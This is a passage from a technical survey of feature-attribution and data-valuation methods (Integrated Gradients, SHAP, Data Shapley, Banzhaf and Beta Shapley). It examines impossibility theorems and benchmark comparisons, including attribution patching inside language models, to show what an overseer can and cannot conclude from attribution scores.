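Unlike a proof, an error rate can reveal that an explanation is wrong, but the analyst still has some freedom in how to measure it. Palumbo and colleagues also checked a published interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. To compare internal states, they had to decide when two lists of decimals count as equal. The description matched the network on every test input when they treated states with the same effect on everything downstream as equal. When they rounded to one decimal place instead, ε for the second stage was 1, the worst possible value. They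 regard their axioms as necessary for a valid interpretation, but perhaps not sufficient.

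## Theorems on what complete attributions cannot reveal

A uniqueness theorem determines which numbers a method must return, but not what an overseer may conclude from them. For some conclusions, the numbers are provably no better a guide than a coin toss. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the result most relevant to the axioms. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and the usual versions of SHAP. People cite completeness and linearity as reasons to trust these methods, and the proof of the methods' limits uses both properties as premises.

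### Attributions as evidence in a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose a bank's model has rejected an applicant, and an overseer wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. The overseer applies a rule to the attributions, such as "a positive attribution means the score would rise". Any rule is allowed, including a randomized one.

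Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Its sensitivity (a term from medical testing, unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability that it answers "rise" when the score would in fact rise. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "fall" when the score would fall. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in the way in question. An overseer who ignores the attributions and answers "rise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so a rule is only worth something if the two add up to more than 1. For any complete and linear method, and any rule, the theorem is that

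specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input that the overseer is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions made of several straight pieces, which is easily true of neural networks.

"Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the list of axioms. It requires only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), each feature gets the attribution its own term would get alone. The usual linearity axiom implies this if the method also satisfies the dummy axiom, because each feature then gets zero from all the other terms. Conditional SHAP can violate this requirement because it can credit a feature that the model ignores, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

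### Two models with the same attribution

Models A and B each have a single feature t, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is f(t) = t. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 at t = 0.8, then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at t = 1. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in t from 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B.

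Suppose the overseer answers "rise" with probability p on seeing an attribution of 1. The answer is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a guess. No rule can raise that sum, because the overseer sees the same attribution in both cases.

The general proof works the same way. In a sum of one-feature functions, linearity isolates the term fᵢ, and completeness then forces the attribution for feature i to be fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline. One can choose any behaviour for fᵢ close to the input, then change the function further away until the average gives the same attribution. The theorem therefore requires a baseline with some weight outside the neighbourhood and models flexible enough to allow such changes.

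The overseer can easily tell A and B apart in the example. The gradient at t = 1 is 1 for A and −1 for B, and a single query at t = 1.1 returns 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Moving the baseline to 0.9 also works, since the attributions become 0.1 and −0.1. But whatever baseline the overseer chooses, other models change direction between that baseline and the input, so the same problem can arise with them.

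At least one later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), misstates the theorem as a proof that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". IG and Baseline Shapley satisfy both properties. The theorem assumes both, so it would apply to no method if they were incompatible.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. For any given rule, some pair of models will make it fail, but trained networks may rarely resemble model B.

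Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average case, which is how often the sign of the attribution is wrong about the model's local behaviour when models are drawn at random from some family. Guessing would be wrong half the time, and how much better the attribution does depends heavily on the family. For f(t) = at + bt², with a and b drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, and again a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. Their signs differ in about 10% of draws. Replacing t² with t¹⁰ raises this to about 22%. So the sign of an attribution can be a decent guide to local behaviour if the model curves gently, but it gets worse as the model bends more sharply near the input.

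Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments comparing what attributions suggested about trained networks with what the networks did. In some tests, three methods that lack completeness did better than IG and SHAP: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input). In other tests, every method was near chance.

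These results are consistent with the theorem, but they do not show that completeness limits how well IG and SHAP perform. The gradient and SmoothGrad also differ from IG and SHAP in using only the model's behavior near the input, which is what the question was about. And if every method is near chance on some tasks, giving up completeness is not enough to succeed on them.

The theorem also concerns only one feature's attribution at one input, and an overseer can compute attributions at several inputs. In the example, the attribution at t = 1.1 is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which distinguishes the two models. But a complete attribution for a one-feature model is just the difference between two of the model's outputs, so the overseer could have learned the same thing by querying the model directly.

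Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Their brute-force test evaluates the model repeatedly near the input and determines the answer from the outputs. Each query is a full run of the model, so the test takes more compute for larger networks. It also requires the overseer to state the question precisely, which Bilodeau and colleagues regard as a main lesson of their work.

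The last restriction is that the question is local, meaning it concerns what happens when the feature changes a little. This matters for tasks such as advising a rejected applicant or clearing a suspect feature. Suppose the output of model D falls from 0 to −0.2 at t = 0.8 and then climbs back to 0 at t = 1. The feature's attribution is 0, but near the input the output moves one for one with t. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it only requires zero attribution for features without any effect, and a feature with zero attribution can still have an effect.

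With a watermark, which is either present or absent, the overseer instead wants to know how the output would change without it. If the baseline lacks the watermark and the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a complete and linear method gives this change exactly. This no longer holds once features interact. In the first section's model, x₁·x₂ + x₁ at (2, 1), removing x₂ lowers the output from 4 to 2, but IG and Baseline Shapley both give x₂ an attribution of 1. Both methods would still alert an overseer to the watermark, and the theorem gives no reason to expect otherwise.

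### Flexible models defeat gradients too

The gradient separates A from B, but that is not enough reason for overseers to prefer it to complete methods, because it can differ greatly between models with nearly identical outputs. Model C, f(t) = t − 0.001·sin(10,000(t − 1)), never differs from A by more than 0.001, yet its slope at t = 1 is 1 − 10 = −9.

| Model | Exact IG or Baseline Shapley | Gradient at t = 1 | Output at t = 1.1 |
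|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight line | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B: rises, then falls | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| C: A with a tiny ripple | about 1 | −9 | about 1.1 |

All three models output 1 at the input. An overseer who uses the sign of the IG attribution is right about A and C, and one who uses the sign of the gradient is right about A and B. The query gives the right answer for all three, but it could fail on a fourth model that changes direction between 1 and 1.1.

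*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a general theory. It considers every model in some class that gives the observed output at the input, then discards those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the original set could. If they can still produce every pattern the original set could, the explanation has revealed nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere.

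By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Limiting how steep the function can be does not change this, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast, as in model C. If there is also a limit on how fast the slope changes, gradients become informative.

SHAP follows the same pattern. Günther and colleagues show that its interventional version is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of bounded depth. The proof uses the fact that the SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled point in its own tiny leaf that contains no such points. The tree can then make any predictions on the sample without changing those SHAP values. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves,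 so it cannot isolate every point in a large enough sample.

The most revealing case is a sum of one-feature functions, each a tree of unlimited depth. SHAP describes these models exactly, giving each feature the value of its own term minus that term's average. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative here, because a term's value at one point does not restrict its value at another. An attribution can therefore satisfy every axiom and describe the model correctly at one input without giving an overseer any information about the model at other inputs.

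An explanation is informative in this sense if it restricts the model's behaviour in any region with positive probability, however small. This is a weak requirement, so the negative results are stronger than the positive ones, and a limit on tree depth does not make SHAP a good auditing tool. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so computing attributions at several inputs does not make them informative when the model class is unrestricted. Günther and colleagues think this may matter little for exploring data or debugging code, but is a problem in safety-critical and legal settings, where people need conclusions they can rely on. They suggest adding other information to an explanation, such as how stable the model is around the input.

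Whether SHAP and the gradient pass depends on how simple the model is, not on whether the method satisfies the completeness axiom. SHAP satisfies it and the gradient does not, but both fail on unrestricted models and pass on simple ones.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why no method is best on all three models in the table. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model to the network in a neighbourhood of an input, and differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the fit. The gradient uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood, SmoothGrad uses random noise around the input, and IG uses the line from zero to the input. KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion use copies of the input with some features set to zero.

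No explanation is therefore best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over the whole input space. For example, the line 2 − t matches model B perfectly near the input, but at the baseline it gives 2 and the model gives 0. If the model being explained is itself linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial. For any other model, Han and colleagues call it futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood. A uniqueness theorem does not specify the neighbourhood, so the overseer has to work it out from the task.

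*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and contrasts this with *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which relies on functions with many straight pieces. For example, IG and the Shapley value give the two features equal shares of the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), which suggests that removing one would halve the output, but removing either one reduces it to zero. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that scores for whole groups of features can represent such functions where scores for single features cannot. This gives an overseer a way forward, which the paper criticises the earlier theorem for not offering, though the overseer would still need to find the right groups.

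### Completeness against local sensitivity

Three years before the related result by Bilodeau and colleagues, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that no method that assigns scores only to input features can satisfy both completeness and weak dependence for all piecewise linear networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and apply a single linear formula in each. Weak dependence requires the attributions to depend only on the formula that applies at the input, which seems reasonable.

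In their example, the model computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), IG gives the following attributions at three inputs in the upper region:

| Input | Attribution for x₁ | Attribution for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The same formula applies at all three inputs, and the output is always three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. But the ranking of the features reverses, because the share of the line from the baseline that lies in each region differs between inputs. The original example jumps to zero when only one feature is above 1, which an ordinary network would not do, but the result does not depend on this jump. The continuous function x₁ + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1) has the same two formulas and produces the same attributions. Baseline Shapley also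 gives these attributions, because the function is a sum of one-feature functions.

The ranking at (1.5, 1.5) is correct about which feature contributed more to the rise from the baseline, namely x₂. But an overseer who used it to decide which feature to change in order to move the output would choose wrongly.

Srinivas and Fleuret trace the conflict to having too few attributions. A linear model of n features has n slopes and a constant, so n attributions cannot record all of it. They also score the constant terms inside the network, and the enlarged set of scores has both properties. However, some of the credit then goes to these constants, which an overseer cannot point to in the input. For the first section's function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, this approach assigns the whole output of 1 to a constant and nothing to x.

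Recourse, meaning advice on how a person could change a decision, can also conflict with robustness. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could make a change that improves the result enough, its attributions point in the direction of such a change. It is robust if small changes in the input never make the attributions jump.

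The function f(x) = x² illustrates why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. Moving right succeeds if x is at least −0.75, and moving left succeeds if x is at most 0.75. To indicate a direction that works, the attribution must be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it changes smoothly, it must pass through zero between those points, where it indicates no direction even though moving either way would succeed. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

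Inspired by one author's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, Fokkema and colleagues built a simple model that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The gradient, SmoothGrad and IG give identical attributions on this model. For one rejected picture, they assigned zero to every pixel, although darkening the background would have made the model accept it.

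IG can also mislead someone about which direction to change an input. For f(x) = e^(−x²) with baseline 0, its attribution at x = 2 is about −0.98, which correctly measures how far the output has fallen from its baseline value. Someone who wants to lower the output further and can change x by at most 1 would take the minus sign to mean that they should decrease x, but decreasing it to 1 would raise the output from 0.02 to 0.37.

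The proof does not use completeness, so dropping that requirement would not resolve the conflict. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first if one has to choose, and they suggest listing several directions instead of one. They also identify models for which the conflict disappears, including linear classifiers, so this is another case where the explanation works if the model is simple.

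### Correlated features and retrained models

All of these theorems concern a single, fixed model. In practice, developers retrain their models, and auditors may want conclusions that survive it. Caraker and colleagues ask when a ranking of features by overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value, can do so. They consider three properties:

- The ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
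- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom, which is about sums.

A four-line proof shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose two features are so strongly correlated that some training runs produce models that rely more on the first and others produce models that rely more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. The ranking is then unfaithful to the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature. The proof doesn't depend on how a method computes its attributions, so it also applies to methods that satisfy Shapley's axioms.

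Suppose a postcode, which can stand in for race, is strongly correlated with income, and the two are about equally useful for predicting default. Caraker and colleagues conclude that a SHAP bias audit of one trained model will then flag the postcode as the more important feature about half the time, and that audits of two separately trained models will disagree half the time. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of the rejected applicants received a different main reason for rejection depending on which model the researchers used.

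An auditor judging the model that a bank actually uses wants to know what that model relies on, and a different result for a retrained model does not make the first result wrong. Caraker and colleagues accept that a ranking from one model correctly reflects that model. The coin toss between retrained models is a serious problem for someone drawing conclusions about the data, a whole training procedure or next month's version of the model. Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of perhaps 25 separately trained models and report ties. This suits those purposes, but it could mislead an auditor about the deployed model, which may depend heavily on the postcode even if the average model does not.

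Correlated features make rankings unstable only if they are also about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features but no unstable rankings. The borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. It is less clear how large the difference in importance must be to keep a ranking stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the ranking flipped 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never flipped in another.

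To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 of the datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), the order of at least one such pair flipped in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

The survey counted a dataset toward the 68% if any pair of features in its ranking was unstable, so the figure is not the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, as the paper's introduction presents it. A dataset with hundreds of features has many pairs that could be unstable. The models also differed only because each tree was trained on a random 80% of the rows and columns, and without that sampling the software produces the same model every time. Most of the datasets come from a benchmarking collection,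 which may not resemble the data that companies use. The survey still shows that unstable pairs are common, so an overseer should be wary of any explanation that depends on the order of two correlated features.

Caraker and colleagues also checked whether the completeness axiom itself makes rankings less stable. One plausible mechanism does not carry over to retraining, because it depends on a fixed total. If two features must share a fixed total, whatever one gains the other loses, so the gap between them varies more. For m features with a fixed total, the variance of the gap between any two is m/(m − 1) times what it would be if the attributions were independent, or twice as large when m = 2. But completeness fixes the total only for one model and one input, and the total changes from one trained model to the next. In their comparison, 41% of feature pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91%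 under permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the model performs. They credit SHAP's advantage to its averaging over many subsets of features, not to completeness.

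## Comparisons of methods that differ in one axiom

SHAP and permutation importance differ in too many ways for any single axiom to explain the gap in stability between them. A better test compares the Shapley value with a method that breaks one of its axioms and satisfies the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) lists three axioms and points out that, for each one, some other method breaks it and satisfies the other two.

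Most of these comparisons come from data valuation, where the players are training examples instead of features. The value function v(S) is the held-out accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in S. Data Shapley, the Shapley value of this game, divides the full model's accuracy among its training examples. An example with the wrong label should get a low value, because it tends to make the model worse. Researchers can therefore test a method on an oversight task with a known answer by flipping some labels, computing the values and checking whether the flipped examples get the lowest ones.

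### Dropping completeness

A semivalue keeps linearity, symmetry and dummy, but need not satisfy completeness. Every semivalue has the form

φᵢ = Σ over k from 0 to n − 1 of wₖ · Dₖ(i)

where Dₖ(i) is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all groups S of k other players, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. Completeness forces every weight to equal 1/n, which gives the Shapley value. Without completeness, the user can choose the weights. Putting all the weight on k = n − 1 gives leave-one-out, which measures how much the output falls when one player leaves the full group. In the first section's model, x₁·x₂ + x₁ at (2, 1), D₀ is (2, 0) and D₁ is (4, 2). Equal weights give (3, 1), as before. Leave-one-out gives (4, 2), which sums to 6 although the output is 4.

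One can think of each semivalue as letting every other player join the group with some probability t. The Shapley value draws t uniformly between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power, fixes t at ½, so every possible group counts equally. Beta Shapley draws t from a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine whether small or large groups count more. With Beta(16,1), t averages 1/17, so in a data set of 200 examples the average group has about 12 members.

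Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that small groups are more informative. A model trained on hundreds of examples hardly changes when it gets one more, whether the label is right or wrong, so random variation can easily hide the effect. In their tests with 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled, the contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples differed clearly in small groups but overlapped in groups of more than about 150.

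They then compared the methods on 15 data sets, using logistic regression and flipping 10% of the labels. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags.

| Method | Groups that count most | Complete? | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | small | no | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | fairly small | no | 0.451 |
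| Data Shapley | all sizes equally | yes | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | fairly large | no | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | large | no | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | only the largest | no | 0.178 |

Beta(16,1) beat Data Shapley on 13 of the 15 data sets, tied on one and lost on one. The largest gap was on a fraud data set, where it scored 0.591 against Data Shapley's 0.427. A specialised method that uses the model's uncertainty to look for label errors averaged 0.42.

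The bottom half of the table shows that dropping completeness doesn't always help. All five methods without completeness satisfy the same three axioms, but two beat Data Shapley and three do far worse. The size of the groups accounts for the difference. Completeness hurts performance here only because, together with the other axioms, it fixes the weights at values that don't suit the task.

Multiplying all the Beta Shapley values by the same number, chosen so that they add up to the required total, restores completeness. If that number is positive, the order of the examples and the list of flagged ones stay the same. The rescaled method is no longer linear, however, because the multiplier depends on v.

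The advantage of giving small groups more weight also depends on the task. When Kwon and Zou used the values to choose a quarter of the data for training, Beta(16,1) reached an average accuracy of 0.757, against 0.749 for Data Shapley and 0.722 for a random choice. When they removed the worst examples from the full data set one at a time, Data Shapley did slightly better than the others. They attribute this to removal starting with a large group, which makes contributions to large groups relevant.

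### Noise from training

Neural networks add another source of noise, because training twice on the same examples can give different accuracies. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) computed values for 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

The Shapley value is vulnerable to noise in training runs because it gives every group size the same total weight. With 200 examples, the single group containing all 199 examples other than the one being valued counts as much as the more than 10⁵⁸ groups of 100 combined. If the training run for that one group goes unusually well or badly, there are no other groups of that size to average out the error. The Banzhaf value gives every group the same weight.

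Wang and Jia prove that this makes the Banzhaf value the most robust semivalue in the worst case. Suppose one example is better than another by at least τ, on average, at every group size. With 20 examples, the smallest amount of noise in v that can reverse their order is 512τ for the Banzhaf value, about 13τ for the Shapley value and τ for leave-one-out. These figures measure the combined noise over all 2²⁰ groups (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), so the noise per group is much smaller. A typical error per group of τ/2 can reverse the order under the Banzhaf value, compared with about τ/80 under the Shapley value.

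The theorem does not reliably predict which method is better at finding bad labels. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on 13 data sets, flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. The Banzhaf value had a higher F1 score than Data Shapley on eight data sets, a lower one on four and the same on one. Wang and Jia describe its overall performance as the best, but its mean score was 0.329, compared with 0.348 for Data Shapley, which won by larger margins. The Banzhaf value won on all four data sets with at least 1,000 examples. In a second task, where examples with higher values were more likely to be used in training, it beat Data Shapley on 12 data sets and tied on the other, but its average advantage in accuracy was less than one percentage point.

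Even these gains may not come entirely from the weights. Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value with a sampling scheme that uses each trained model to update the values of all the examples at once, and they prove that no other semivalue has an equally efficient scheme of this kind. With the same number of training runs, the Banzhaf value can therefore be more accurate simply because it is easier to estimate.

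Their experiment also weakens the case for small groups. They report Beta(16,1) on only nine of their data sets, because it was numerically unstable on the four larger ones. It lost to Data Shapley on seven of the nine, though it had won on eight of them in the earlier study. The axioms were the same in both studies, but the later one used neural networks instead of logistic regression and a different rule for flagging examples. A neural network trained on a dozen examples may be too erratic to reveal much about the value of a thirteenth. An overseer who chose between the two methods by whether they satisfy completeness would have picked the better one for most of these data sets in only one of the studies.

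### The same change for features

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, applied semivalues to features and found the opposite pattern in a simulation, where the largest groups carried the most signal. This happened because they used the value function from conditional SHAP, which can credit a feature for what it reveals about other features.

Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.6, and both equal 1 in the input. If x₂ is revealed first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.6, because a high x₂ suggests a high x₁. If it is revealed second, it adds nothing. The Shapley value averages the two cases, giving x₂ an attribution of 0.3 and x₁ 0.7. Leave-one-out gives x₁ 0.4 and x₂ zero. This violates completeness, since the attributions sum to 0.4 and the output is 1, but zero is the correct attribution for a feature that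 the model ignores.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises Shapley values for this kind of error, which can lead a researcher to select irrelevant features. Interventional SHAP also gives x₂ zero here and is complete, so the error can be avoided without giving up completeness.

Leave-one-out has its own drawback, because contributions to large groups are hard to estimate. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, its estimation error was 9.23, against 6.16 for the Shapley value. WeightedSHAP therefore tries 13 sets of weights, including those of leave-one-out and the Shapley value, and picks the best on a measure the user chooses. Kwon and Zou chose a measure of how well the top-ranked features recover the model's prediction. It adds up the gaps between the actual prediction and those expected from the top feature alone, the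 top two, and so on. In the simulation, the total was 0.77 for WeightedSHAP, 1.49 for leave-one-out and 1.65 for the Shapley value.

WeightedSHAP could not have lost to the Shapley value on this measure, because the Shapley weights are among its candidates. More informative is a second measure that it did not optimise, which is how accurately the top features predict the true outcome. WeightedSHAP also did better on that, across four regression and four classification data sets. On one fraud data set it reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, a level the Shapley value never reached. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one.)

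Comparing WeightedSHAP with the Shapley value also fails to isolate the effect of completeness. For any fixed weights, WeightedSHAP is a semivalue and therefore linear, but it chooses its weights based on the model, so its attributions for a sum of two models may not equal the sum of its attributions for each. The user's measure also adds information about the task that the Shapley value does not use. Much of the improvement could come from tuning the weights to that measure.

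### Choosing features and data

Finding bad examples only requires telling good players from bad ones. Choosing the best set is harder because players can duplicate each other. Suppose features A and B are copies, so that either one, or both together, adds 6 points of accuracy, and C always adds another 4. The Shapley value is 3 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Someone who keeps only the feature with the highest Shapley value would choose C and gain 4 points, although A or B would give 6.

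Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If only contributions to the empty group count, the values of A, B and C are 6, 6 and 4. Ranking by these values gives the best single feature but the wrong pair, since A and B together are worth only 6, while A and C are worth 10. The best order is A, C, B. No method that satisfies symmetry can produce this order, because A and B are interchangeable and must get the same value, so C cannot rank between them. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues more broadly that the Shapley axioms were meant for dividing rewards between players, and that there is no clear reason to expect the importance of features to be additive, especially when they interact.

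Copies cause the same trouble with training data. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data suppliers. In one case, each supplier has different data that adds a third of the total accuracy. In the other, suppliers 1 and 2 have the same data, worth two thirds, and supplier 3 has data worth the remaining third. Every supplier has a Data Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But a buyer who can afford only two suppliers and wants the highest accuracy can choose any pair in the first case and must include supplier 3 in the second.

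They turn this into a theorem modelled on the impossibility result for complete and linear attributions. If v can be any function, then in the worst case no rule based on Data Shapley values can compare the accuracy of two sets of data more reliably than a guess. The result also holds for leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, so giving up completeness does not avoid the problem. In the example with three suppliers, the Banzhaf values are also 1/3 in both cases.

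When a dataset mixes clean and bad examples, Data Shapley is guaranteed to rank the clean ones first if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, whatever the other examples are. But the same is true of every semivalue without negative weights, because the gap in value between a clean and a bad example is then an average of accuracy differences that are never negative. The guarantee therefore depends on this property of the data and does not require completeness.

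The experiments in the same paper fit this account. When the researchers flipped many labels, the sets that Data Shapley selected matched or beat the best of 50,000 random sets. On clean data, its selected sets were about as good as an average random set. Data Shapley is therefore useful for finding examples that are plainly wrong, but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, computed the best possible order for adding examples on eight data sets and compared it with existing methods, including Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value. The best existing method fell 8% to 24% short of the optimum, and on one data set that method was random ordering.

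Chi and colleagues also made examples increasingly similar by averaging the features of examples from the same class. Data Shapley's mean accuracy fell from 0.738 to 0.595, Beta Shapley's from 0.706 to 0.597 and the Banzhaf value's from 0.720 to 0.590. Duplication lowered each method's accuracy by at least 0.1, while the three methods never differed from one another by more than about 0.03. Chi and colleagues explain that all three approximate v by adding up a separate score for each example, so they cannot account for a second copy adding nothing. Their own method, which tracks how many validation examples the chosen training examples already cover, does better mainly when few training examples are chosen. With 500 examples it averages 0.828, against 0.821 for Beta Shapley and 0.820 for Data Shapley.

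### Giving up linearity

The uniqueness proof used linearity to extend the result from simple games to all games. Linearity also forces many different value functions to share the same attributions, as in the example with three suppliers. In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that linearity causes poor rankings. They present two four-player games where ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible order for each game separately. When they add the two games, the Shapley values also add, and the resulting order is the worst possible for the combined game.

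Their alternative fits the value function with a constant plus one score per player and uses the scores as attributions. The fit minimises the sum of |error|^p over all groups of players. With p = 2, this gives the Banzhaf value, which is linear. For any other finite p above 1, the method is nonlinear when there are more than two players, but it still satisfies symmetry, dummy and the other axioms that the Banzhaf value satisfies. Changing p is therefore a clean way to test the effect of linearity alone.

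Li and colleagues ran this test with features as the players, on tree-based models for 12 data sets. They added features in ranked order and summed the expected output after each step, so a ranking scores higher when it puts the features that raise the output first.

| Method | Linear? | Compared with the Banzhaf value on 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | no | better on 1, equal on 1, worse on 10 |
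| p = 5 | no | better on 11, worse on 1 |
| p = ∞ | no | better on 4, worse on 8 |

All three methods in the table break linearity, but only one does well. A higher p gives more weight to the groups with the largest prediction errors, and with p = ∞ only the single largest error matters. The results suggest that some extra weight on large errors helps but too much hurts. As with completeness, dropping the axiom allows better methods but does not show which ones are better.

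Some gains are also tiny. On one data set, p = 5 scores 8.04 and the Banzhaf value scores 8.01, although on another the scores are 27.27 and 24.53. Li and colleagues also tested the egalitarian least core, a nonlinear method from game theory that keeps completeness. It beat the best of ten Beta Shapley settings, including the Shapley value itself, on six of the 12 data sets. A ranking that raises the output quickly is useful for finding which features drive a prediction, but the test does not measure whether the model should ignore any of those features.

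### Integrated Gradients inside language models

The comparisons so far suggest that the Shapley value is replaceable. A method derived from IG has a better record at finding a circuit, the set of internal components and connections that a language model uses for a particular behaviour.

The direct way to test a component is activation patching. One runs the model on a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", replaces the component's activation a with the activation a′ from a different prompt, and records how much the model's preference for the right answer, m, changes. This is leave-one-out for components, with the second prompt as the baseline, and it needs a separate run for each one. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient:

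(a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

This is gradient times input with a baseline, applied inside the network. Like the gradient, it can miss a component that matters if m has flattened out. The IG variants average the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. One variant moves the activations in a straight line from a′ to a, one layer at a time. The other moves only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words, and the network computes the activations at each step.

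Neither variant will miss a component just because the gradient is zero at the end of the path, but only the variant that moves the activations is complete in any useful sense. With enough steps, its attributions within a layer add up to the effect of replacing all the activations that it moves together. The attributions of the variant that moves the inputs generally do not add up this way. Suppose an input t goes from 0 to 1, a component computes a = t², and the output is m = a², so both a and m rise by 1. Because a rises by 1, each method's attribution equals the gradient it uses. Plain attribution patching uses the gradient at the end, 2a, and gives 2. Moving the activation averages 2a over a and gives the correct answer, 1. Moving the input averages 2t² over t and gives 2/3. More steps would not fix this error, because a does not change at a constant rate as the input moves.

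If completeness explains why IG helps, moving the activations should work better than moving the inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested both variants in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that study the internals of language models. They used five steps and four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions.

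For each method, they built circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring connections, replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the second prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The distance score is the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so 0 is perfect. The performance ratio is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, and can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for that answer. They also trained a small model with a known circuit and measured how well each method recovered it, where 1 is perfect. The first two columns below are averages over the 11 combinations of model and task.

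| Method | Distance (lower is better) | Performance ratio (higher is better) | Recovery of known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.075 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| IG, moving the inputs | 0.068 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
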